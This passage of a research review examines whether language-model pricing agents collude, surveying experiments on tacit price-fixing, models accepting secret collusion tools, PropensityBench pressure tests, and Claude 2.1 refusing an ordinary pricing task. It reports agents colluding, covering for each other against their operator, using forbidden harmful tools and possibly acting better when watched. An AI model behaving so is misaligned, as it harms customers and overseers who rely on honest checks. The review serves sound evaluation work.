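Calvano and colleagues checked for such failures. When they removed the programs' memory, the profit gain fell to little more than the rounding of prices would produce. In the setting they examined most closely, about half of the sessions ended with each program playing a best reply to the other, and the average program missed only 0.2 per cent of the profit it could have made. The dispute continued when Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) analysed programs that learn only from the prices they charge. In a later reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the programs explore. They maintain that programs learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random rather than mechanically.

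At a weight of 0.35 on future profit, the table above implies that two sellers could hold a price of $1.85 and keep about 97 per cent of the extra profit from a perfect cartel. The Q-learning programs achieved a profit gain of 16 per cent, and rounding alone could produce a gain of 12 per cent. They didn't find the profitable and stable arrangement that existed, which supports the claim that finding collusion takes some skill, though the skill may be very narrow.

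The Q-learning programs did in a sense acquire opponent modelling, since each one's table encodes how its rival tends to respond. A program forced to undercut would lower its own price again as soon as it regained control, before the rival had reacted, which suggests that its table already reflected the likely price war. But each program could only set the price of one product in one simulated market, so this kind of collusion doesn't require general ability. It doesn't require a cooperative disposition either, if that means giving weight to a rival's profit, because each program maximised only its own. Calvano and colleagues nevertheless write of the programs' "stubborn propensity to collude". The phrase is accurate because the programs colluded reliably without being told to, which shows that training on profit alone can produce such a propensity.

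### High prices with no threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that collusive prices can arise without punishment. In their main model, customers buy one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, and production costs nothing. Competition drives the price almost to zero, while a monopolist would charge 1.

The seller that enters first uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the profit it would have earned from the best single price in hindsight, minus the profit it did earn. The algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other seller does. This is a reasonable way to set prices, and no one would consider it a threat. The seller that enters second draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever happens.

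Suppose the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The best choice is p = 0.5, so a no-regret algorithm will end up charging about that and earning about 0.25 a round. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 a round on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

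That example is simple arithmetic, and a second seller that chose its distribution more carefully would do better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers always get at least a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, provided the second earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. The proven share is small, but their numerical work suggests that prices can reach about 74 per cent of the monopoly level. They also show that such a pair of strategies can be in equilibrium, with neither seller having a reason to change its algorithm. This is possible if the first seller meets a stricter standard, under which it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another in hindsight, and the second uses a suitable fixed distribution. When both sellers meet the stricter standard, prices become competitive.

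In the model studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, high prices come from commitment. One seller has installed an algorithm that adapts, and the other can take advantage of this by leaving it room to charge more. This takes little skill, since random pricing is good enough, and neither seller has to be well disposed towards the other. It is less clear whether this is collusion. The second seller ignores everything its rival does, which is unusual for coordination, although whoever chose its prices may have known exactly how the rival's algorithm would adapt. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of collusion. Buyers pay too much whether or not the, term applies, but a capability test of the two sellers would reveal nothing alarming. The model also leaves out buyers who stop buying when prices rise, and their response would limit the harm in most markets.

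### What does prior knowledge change?

A defender of the capability view can answer the Q-learning results by pointing out how long the programs took to learn. With moderate settings, their behaviour took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, and more than a year and a half at one a minute. Prices began to rise well before the end, as Calvano and colleagues note, and they chose slow learners on purpose. But few firms would let a program charge random prices for months while it learned. The two programs also trained only against each other, so each adapted to one particular partner.

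A language model starts with far more knowledge than an unskilled agent, because its training data include textbook accounts of price wars and cartels. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairs of patient agents settled on high prices after about 195 rounds. If a skilled agent can do in a few hundred rounds what takes an unskilled one most of a million rounds, then skill decides whether collusion happens within the life of a real market. This claim is weaker than the original one, that collusion takes planning and opponent modelling, but it is more plausible, and it is the one that matters to a competition authority.

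However, the same training data can also shape a model's disposition. A model trained on many accounts of ruinous price wars may be more inclined to avoid them from the start than one trained mostly on accounts of fierce competition. Prior knowledge shortens the search for a collusive arrangement because it helps an agent both plan and predict what the other side will do.

### Which stable outcome do agents reach?

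Expectations matter because many outcomes are stable. At a weight of 0.95, every price in the table above can last, and so can the competitive price. Skill at working out the best reply doesn't determine which price agents reach, because each price is a best reply to a rival who is already playing it. Two equally skilled pairs of agents could therefore reach very different prices without either pair making a mistake. A pair may settle near $1.90 if both agents expect high prices to be matched, or stay at $1.473 if both expect to be undercut.

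The Q-learning programs had the same difficulty. Although the two sellers in each session were identical at the start, they settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In another 37 per cent they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest prices moved in cycles. The outcome depended on chance events in their earlier play. Kang avoided the problem by describing the cooperative arrangement in the prompt, and therefore treats success as evidence of what agents can do once they hold favourable beliefs about each other. Kang notes that research on human players has found that having an equilibrium available is "necessary but not sufficient" for high levels of cooperation.

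Differences between firms should make agreement harder, since the two sides may want different arrangements. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, doubts that price signals alone could settle such a disagreement. Yet when Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's costs to a quarter of the other's, the profit gain fell only from 85 to 71 per cent, with the less efficient firm taking a disproportionate share. Their pricing programs, however, had hundreds of thousands of rounds to find a way to divide the gains. Agents meeting for the first time would need some shared idea of where to start.

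A skilled agent could try to find out what its rival will accept. If it raises its price from $1.473 to $1.925 and the rival doesn't follow, its profit for that round drops from 22.30 to about 11.8, a loss of 10.5. If the rival follows in the next round and stays there, both firms gain 11.45 in every later round, which is worth about 218 today at a discount factor of 0.95. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 5 per cent. A patient agent should therefore try the higher price even if it has no liking for cooperation. This is the best defence of the capability view against the problem of many stable outcomes.

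If a firm would have to keep its prices high alone for ten rounds before its rival followed, the same arithmetic requires a chance of success above 61 per cent. Whether a rival recognises a high price as an invitation to collude, and how soon, depends partly on its skill and partly on habits it has learned. Those habits needn't include any concern for the other firm. They could be as slight as the sentence about avoiding a price war that Fish and colleagues put into an agent's notes, which was enough to raise its prices. An agent with such a habit has a propensity to collude that a test of its planning would miss.

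### When the victim is the agent's own principal

Price-fixing agents serve the firms that deploy them, at least until a regulator intervenes, so an instruction to maximise profit already gives them a motive to collude. A model that checks another model's code is different, because if it colluded it would be working against the company that runs it.

Strategic skill is not enough to sustain collusion if the checker's only goal is to report flaws correctly. Covering for the other model serves that goal less well than honest checking, so C is smaller than N. The critical weight in the stability condition, (D − C) ÷ (D − N), is then greater than 1, and no amount of patience or foresight can make collusion worthwhile. A more skilled checker with this goal would find more flaws.

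Models need a reason to cover up for each other. It might be a goal that they share and the company doesn't, such as keeping both of them in service, or it might be a badly designed reward. If two models check each other's work and each earns credit when its own work passes, they can trade approvals. Much as in the pricing game, each model approves the other's work as long as the other does the same, and each can punish a rejection by rejecting in turn. In that case the company's own reward provides the motive, and strategic skill may be enough for the models to collude. Where the rewards are sound, a test of skill can show only how well the models would collude if they had a reason to, so the designer also needs evidence about the goals they actually pursue.

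## Do more capable models collude more?

If strategic skill is enough to produce collusion, stronger models should collude more than weaker ones in the same market. A 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, cited by Fish and colleagues, found a similar pattern in people. Managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers preferred to undercut and overestimated the gains. The less skilled managers also fought more price wars and earned lower profits. The evidence for language models is less clear, partly because hardly anyone has designed an experiment to answer the question.

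### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Before testing GPT-4 against a rival, Fish and colleagues gave five models the easier task of setting prices as the only seller in a market. Each model had three runs of 300 rounds each to find the most profitable price. GPT-4 found it in all three, and after the first 100 rounds it captured 99 per cent of the possible profit in nearly every round. The other four models never found it. Claude Instant always settled on a wrong price, GPT-3.5 settled on a price in only one run, and Llama 2 Chat 13B couldn't give its answers in the required format. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, and one refusal mentioned the risk of taking advantage of consumers.

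The researchers then used only GPT-4 in the two-firm market. This was sensible, since a model that can't price a product without competition is poorly suited to a study of collusion. But we therefore don't know how the four weaker models would have behaved with a rival. They might have undercut each other, overcharged by mistake or copied each other's prices. Claude 2.1 also failed the earlier single-firm test largely because it was unwilling, so even that simple test of ability partly measured propensity.

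When both agents were GPT-4, the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Over 21 runs with the undercutting wording, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was 28.6 a round. This profit gain of about 0.55 compares with nearly 1 over 21 runs with the profit wording.

The undercutting wording gave the agents no new information. Fish and colleagues later asked agents with each wording 20 times, before any trading, whether pricing below a competitor would usually increase sales, and the agents always said yes. However, agents with the two wordings responded differently to rivals' prices. When a rival changed its price by 10 cents, agents with the profit wording moved theirs by about 1 cent in the same direction in the next round, and agents with the undercutting wording moved theirs by about 0.2 cents.

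Prompt wording could also remove almost all of the effect. In a related experiment, two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Over 12 runs with each wording, agents told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while agents told that higher bids win more often made 0.6 per cent.

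In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs with the profit wording, the average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43. The median profit was higher, at 29.19, so a few runs must have gone badly for the sellers, but even the median gives a gain of only 0.60. GPT-4 had come close to 1 with the same wording. The researchers conclude that collusive pricing has persisted through two years of rapid progress. Their data support that conclusion but give no sign that progress made the collusion worse. The researchers also updated the agents' memory and the way the instructions reached the model, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

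*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a replication, supports the same conclusion. It kept the original prompts and market but used DeepSeek-V3.1, a much newer model than GPT-4, for 21 runs with each wording. DeepSeek-V3.1 had passed the single-seller test, which DeepSeek-V3 had failed. With the profit wording, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent went above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price fell below the competitive level. We can therefore infer little from the single-seller test about how far a model will raise prices when it has a rival.

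### Similar skill, different cooperation

The pricing studies cover few models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games and collected almost 827,000 decisions. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, usually played over ten rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets none. Two firms that could each charge a high or low price would face much the same choice.

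The models scored similarly in games of skill, from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth, which reflects how well a model reasons about other players' reasoning. Their cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 per cent of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
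|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | two small Haiku models | 39.3% and 39.8% |
| Anthropic | four larger models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

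Affonso finds that a model's developer is a better predictor of how much it cooperates than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Size still seems to matter within a family. Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its small ones, and GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini or Nano. Across generations, cooperation fell in OpenAI's models and rose in Google's. Affonso measures OpenAI's decline from a Mini model to a Nano model, which exaggerates it, but the rate also fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent. Google's rate rose almost sevenfold over three generations of Flash models.

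A model's choice in the last round of a ten-round game gives some evidence of why it cooperates, because it has no future profit to protect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth, roughly as a skilled and selfish player would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round, which foresight can't explain. Affonso suggests that models that cooperate in the last round treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that they may not have applied the logic of a last round. A test of planning ability would not have predicted this difference between the two models.

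If equally skilled models can differ in their disposition to collude, one might keep prices high for months while another that reasons just as well about its rivals undercuts them every week. A threshold based on strategic skill alone could classify both models the same way.

A firm could also change its agent's disposition unintentionally by upgrading its model. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The table shows a smaller but still large change, with defection nearly doubling from about 50 to 94 per cent.

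These results may not apply to collusion, for two reasons. First, all 25 models were fairly capable, so the study can't show the effect of a very large difference in skill. Second, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma harms nobody outside the game. A model might cooperate there because it favours fairness, and refuse to overcharge customers for the same reason. Affonso's bargaining games suggest that cooperation is a narrow trait, since the models that cooperated most did not demand any less when dividing a sum.

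### How much depends on the setting?

Keppo and colleagues tested the same model in different circumstances. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. Two patient sellers, who gave next round's profit the usual weight of 0.95, reached an average price of $1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price. By the demand formula, this gives a profit gain of about 0.91.

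When one of the two sellers cared only about the current round, the average price was 10 per cent above the competitive level. When both cared about future rounds but one could not see its rival's past prices, the average was 7 per cent above that level. The model would have scored the same on a test of its ability in all three conditions.

In a typical run with unequal data, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and the better-informed seller settled at $1.55. At those prices the informed seller earns about 27.7 a round and the other about 24.8, both more than under competition. But the informed seller was hardly colluding, because its price was close to the roughly $1.53 that would earn it the most in a single round against a rival at $1.60. Prices stayed up mainly because the other seller kept charging $1.60.

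The effect of patience depends on how strongly the instructions tell agents to disregard the future. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents in 12 runs that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685. Keppo and colleagues used a stronger instruction, telling their impatient sellers to give the future no weight.

Keppo and colleagues also tested other differences between sellers. When the language model competed against a Q-learning program that had finished training, the price ended only 2 per cent above the competitive level. It ended 8 per cent above that level when the program kept learning, and neither pairing settled within 1,000 rounds. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the final price, which was still 21 per cent above the competitive level, but the sellers took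 458 rounds to converge instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues compare prices in every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand function, the competitive price falls as sellers join, so in markets with more than two sellers this comparison understates how far prices were above the competitive level. The last column below shows the increase recalculated from each market's own competitive price.

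| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Average price reached | Increase as published | Increase recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.93 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers settled on exactly the price a monopolist would choose, $2.00, although that is also an obvious round number. Relative to the competitive price, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did, and five still kept them well above it. Markets with four and five sellers took longer to converge, as Keppo and colleagues report, but some of that delay would appear even if adding sellers did not change their strategies. Their convergence rule requires every pair of prices to stay within 5 per cent for 100 rounds, and five sellers form ten pairs, while two form only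 one.

They also repeated the main conditions with GPT-5-mini, which they describe as more capable, in five runs each. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, or 57 per cent above the competitive price. This is well above the monopoly price that a cartel would charge, and if both sellers charge it, the profit gain is only about 0.14. The stronger model therefore looks much more collusive by price than by profit.

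The price fell to $2.00 when one of the two GPT-5-mini sellers was impatient, and to $2.09 when one had less data. Keppo and colleagues take this as further evidence that collusion is fragile. Yet these differences helped the sellers' profits, because both prices are closer to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average, the profit gain would rise to about 0.96 and 0.83, respectively. When both GPT-5-mini sellers were impatient, they charged $1.05, barely above cost, although sellers seeking short-term profit should have charged about $1.47. The smaller DeepSeek model had charged almost exactly that.

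### Markets where the sellers use different models

Real competitors may buy their pricing agents from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four developers in a market with four sellers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All four had reasoning switched off or set to a minimum and received a shortened version of the profit wording. Each of the 11 model combinations ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price in this market is $1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is $2.05.

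| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| 4 Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| 4 DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| 4 GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | $2.06 | 0.35 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | $1.55 | −0.04 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | $1.55 | −0.11 |
| 1 of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

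The GPT sellers had the highest average price but the lowest profit gain, which was the result of bad pricing, not collusion. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around $3, and their written plans had only rules for staying near their rivals' prices, with no profit calculations. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at $3.00. This left each firm with less than half the competitive profit, although the agents described the result in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

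Opening prices explain much of what happened. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50 (220 cases for each model). Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly levelled off. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. With so little punishment, these high prices may not count as collusion by the strict standard of Calvano and colleagues. They could come from a tendency to start high and then change little.

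A rival can exploit this reluctance. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek sellers charged an average of $1.79 and Gemini sellers $1.85, but DeepSeek's profit gain was 0.87 compared with Gemini's 0.59. Lee finds the same pattern across pairings of the three models other than GPT, where the model that pulled prices up most earned the least. Fish and colleagues had seen something similar in 21 runs between GPT-4 agents with different instructions. The agent with the profit wording charged more and earned less than the agent with the undercutting wording.

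Lee agrees with Keppo and colleagues that a market doesn't become competitive just because its sellers use different models. Gemini and Claude together had the highest profit gain of any combination, and the larger and smaller DeepSeek models also kept prices high together. Lee's mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the uniform ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar collusion in same-model and mixed pairs when firms chose quantities instead of prices.

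Both studies also suggest that one seller that keeps changing its price can stop a whole market from settling. The Q-learning programs had this effect when paired with the DeepSeek model, as did GPT-5 nano with every other model in Lee's experiment. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. Prices can still be high in a market that doesn't settle. The markets shared by Gemini and GPT averaged $2.06, almost exactly the monopoly price.

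Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to adopt different algorithms. Lee's results make that look risky, since replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the profit gain from 0.24 to 0.73. Keppo and colleagues based their advice on matching a language model against a Q-learning program, and they never matched language models from different developers. Their advice may hold for very different kinds of algorithm but not for two chatbots from rival companies.

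Lee's estimates for particular mixtures are rough. After correcting for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixing effects remains significant in the main test, although the low result for the market with one of each model remains significant in a second test. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed sign between the two days of data collection.

### Has anyone varied capability alone?

Testing whether capability causes collusion would require changing a model's ability while keeping its developer, training and instructions the same, and none of these studies quite does that. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ in almost every aspect of their training, as do the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini.

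Lee describes capability as roughly constant across the four models, but the similarity is in their pricing, as each is at the bottom of a price list. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 20 times as much as GPT-5 nano per word of input. Lee also didn't repeat the single-seller test that Fish and colleagues had used. GPT-5 nano may have failed to collude because it was too weak to find a profitable price, rather than because it lacked a tendency to collude.

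Keppo and colleagues came closest with their larger and smaller DeepSeek models, which have the same developer and similar training. But they didn't run two of the smaller models against each other, so the result shows only that one weaker partner slows collusion. In the two-firm pricing game above, a still smaller DeepSeek model reached a price of $1.67 under a plain profit instruction, compared with $1.80 in Keppo and colleagues' study. That fits the idea that larger models collude more easily, though the two prices come from different prompts and research groups.

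In these studies, more capable models do not reliably collude more. Larger models cooperated more within some families, but newer ones cooperated less at OpenAI and more at Google. GPT-5.2 earned less from high prices than GPT-4 had. The Shanghai fraud experiment also found only a loose link with general ability. The results are consistent with a minimum level of skill, below which a model can't keep a price that is both high and profitable. Above that level, differences in training, wording and setting seem to matter more than further gains in skill. The minimum is only inferred, because the models that failed the single-seller test never faced a rival.

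Most of these results also describe models that developers have since replaced. These include GPT-4 and the four models that failed alongside it, the DeepSeek reasoning models, and GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's flagship when Fish and colleagues tested it. Even the newest models in Affonso's study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, now have successors. Lee's models were still on sale in September 2026, but they were the cheapest available and were set to reason as little as possible. Nobody has yet published comparable results for the strongest models of October 2026, and older models are a poor guide to them because the relation between capability and collusion is so irregular.

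### Does collusion belong to the model or to the group?

Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model". The uniform markets support this, since the same prompt and market produced a profit gain of 0.79 with Claude and 0.24 with DeepSeek. Each model's opening prices are also very stable.

These traits don't always carry over from one game to another. In Lee's market, four copies of GPT-5 Nano charged more than any other group, although the model almost never cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma and so might have been expected to undercut its rivals. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated in about 40 per cent of Affonso's choices, well below Google's newest models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did at least as well as Gemini at keeping prices profitable in Lee's market. The versions and settings may differ between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

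The results from mixed markets are harder to reconcile with Lee's conclusion. A DeepSeek seller had an average profit gain of 0.87 when it shared the market with Gemini, 0.39 with Claude, 0.26 with GPT and 0.12 when all four models were present, although its abilities and instructions stayed the same. The model has certain tendencies, such as its opening price and how readily it responds to a price cut, but whether these lead to collusion depends on the other sellers and on what each of them can see. A developer who tested DeepSeek only against copies of itself would have reported a profit gain of 0.24 and would not have known that it could reach 0.87 alongside Gemini.

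## How reliably can a propensity to collude be measured?

A capability test can't distinguish between equally capable models that differ in their inclination to collude, like many of those in Affonso's study, and it could miss a change in inclination that comes with training. The harm to customers depends on whether sellers actually collude, so a developer has reason to measure propensity as well.

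*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to measure propensity. A model may gain a skill after it is tested, through further training or a new tool, so it is useful for a developer to know beforehand whether the model is inclined to misuse that skill.

### Would a model accept a secret advantage?

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models tools for colluding and recorded whether they accepted. Each offer went to one of four players in a game. A player that accepted chose a partner, who received a separate invitation. The tool worked only if both agreed, and refusing carried no penalty. One tool was a private message channel for the pair, and the other gave both partners secret strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

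The researchers used two games. In Liar's Bar, players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming that they match the round's target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers, so the risk of elimination rises from 1 in 6 on the first pull to certainty on the sixth. Partners can benefit by never challenging each other's bluffs. In Cleanup, players collect apples beside a river, and the apples stop growing if nobody cleans up the river. A player can also freeze a neighbour for five steps, so partners can spare each other and freeze everyone else.

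Zeng and Rudzicz tested 12 models, making each offer 500 times to the four smallest and 100 times to the others. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both often acknowledged the unfairness when they explained their decisions, but GPT-4.1 accepted for the strategic benefit and Claude refused on grounds of fairness. Testing only whether models understand that an arrangement is unfair would not have distinguished these two.

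GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3 per cent of its acceptances led to a working partnership, because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude turned it down.

To measure the tools' effects, the researchers ran full games with the four smallest models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Liar's Bar, the partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent once they had a private channel, and about three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game, while the other players' score fell from 3.9 to 3.1. In Cleanup, the partners gained little, but the others' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3. Small models can therefore do real damage to other players with these tools. The larger models were only offered the tools, so how they would have played is unknown.

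### How much does the wording of an offer matter?

Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in five other ways. The table shows how often three of the models accepted the private channel and the hints.

| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (channel / hints) | Qwen2.5-72B (channel / hints) | GPT-4.1 (channel / hints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: secret and unfair | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
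| Neutral: private, no mention of unfairness or opponents | 100% / 49% | 58% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Standard, without naming the game's designer as the source | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 52% / 100% |
| Standard, without the label "unfair" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
| With ethical concerns | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| With ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

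Removing a single element of the standard offer did not change Claude's behavior, but removing all the hostile language at once led it to accept the private channel every time. GPT-4.1 switched to refusing every time when the offer raised ethical concerns. A tester could therefore report either model as never colluding or always colluding, depending on the wording of the offer.

When the researchers used similar neutral wording to offer Claude and Qwen harmless tools that were open to all players, the two models accepted them 0 to 37 per cent of the time, less often than the secret tools. The wording therefore didn't simply make them agree to anything. The objective also mattered for some models. Without an instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, though it still always took the private channel.

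Zeng and Rudzicz advise evaluators to keep the tool and the procedure fixed, vary the wording, and include both neutral offers and fair alternatives. They reason that someone who wants an agent to join a secret arrangement has no motive to call it unfair, so a model that refuses only when it reads that word offers little protection. They also recommend reporting acceptance rates across many paraphrases, because a model's answer to any one prompt hardly varies. The four smallest models accepted all 4,000 of their standard offers. Repeating a single prompt a hundred times shows how consistent the answer is, but doesn't show whether the model would answer other wordings the same way.

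Requiring models to refuse the neutral offer is a demanding standard, because a model that accepts a private channel in a card game may reasonably guess that the game allows it. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, since the other players haven't agreed to the tool and can't detect it. That seems fair for the standard offer, which makes this explicit, but harder to defend for the neutral one.

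### What do models do under pressure?

PropensityBench applies a similar idea to other dangers. Sehwag and colleagues gave an agent a task and two tools, and told it that either tool would complete the task. They told it not to use one of the tools and described the damage that tool would do. Because the tools were simulated, the test could measure willingness separately from skill. A model that didn't know how to break into a computer could still choose a tool for doing so.

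The researchers rigged the safe tool to return an error every time and told the agent that the fault lay in the system behind the tool. If the agent held out, it received up to 12 messages of rising urgency from increasingly senior people. The messages might describe a closer deadline, a larger financial loss or weaker oversight. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself), and each runs with six kinds of pressure. The score for each area is

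propensity score = scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool at least once ÷ all scenarios

and a model's overall score is the average across the four areas. The table gives results for six of the 12 models.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
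| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the harmful tool in more than six times as many scenarios as Claude did. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept its function and the warnings about it. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99 per cent of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the scores.

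Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between these results and a popular ranking of general ability. That supports measuring propensity separately from ability, although 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The scores probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. An agent could take up to 156 turns in a scenario, and a single use of the harmful tool counted against it. Using that tool was also the only way to finish the task.

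PropensityBench already has a small category for "undesirable coordination" between agents, with 25 scenarios. A fuller test of collusion could give a supermarket's agent a profit target and two tools. One would find savings in the supermarket's own costs, and the other would send planned prices to a rival's agent and wait for it to match them. The tester would make the first tool fail, add messages about mounting losses, and try harmless-sounding names for the second tool, such as "market alignment". The test would also need a range of simulated rivals, because some would reject the proposal, as Claude rejected GPT-4.1's.

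This design would work for explicit collusion, where the agent has to do something distinct and forbidden. Tacit collusion involves no forbidden tool, because an agent uses the same price-setting tool to compete and to collude. A tester would have to judge the agent's responses to a rival over many rounds, and those responses depend on skill as well as willingness to collude.

### How easily does the tendency shift?

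In the standard pricing game, Garra tested whether three interventions could lower the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs per condition. The measure was a collusion index, which works like the profit gain but uses prices:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473)

With the profit wording and no intervention, the sellers charged $1.730 on average, for an index of 0.57. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced the index to 0.24, although six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Simulated damages for overcharging brought it down to 0.08. In that condition, the profit that each seller saw was

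profit shown = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

and the chance of detection rose with the market price. The sellers didn't know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.

The third intervention added a seller that chose its prices at random around $1.47. The two DeepSeek sellers then charged $1.325 on average, below the new market's competitive price of about $1.38. Their index, recalculated for that market, was −0.37.

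The damages changed which prices were profitable, and the extra seller changed the demand the others faced, so lower prices in those conditions may be sensible responses to a different market. The warning didn't change the market, so its effect is better evidence that the tendency to collude itself changed. But that effect was smaller than the effect of choosing between the two original instruction texts. With the undercutting wording and no intervention, the index was −0.17. Garra describes the results as exploratory because they come from one model and few runs.

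If a model prices more competitively when it believes someone is watching, a test that it recognises as a test could make it look safer than it is.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

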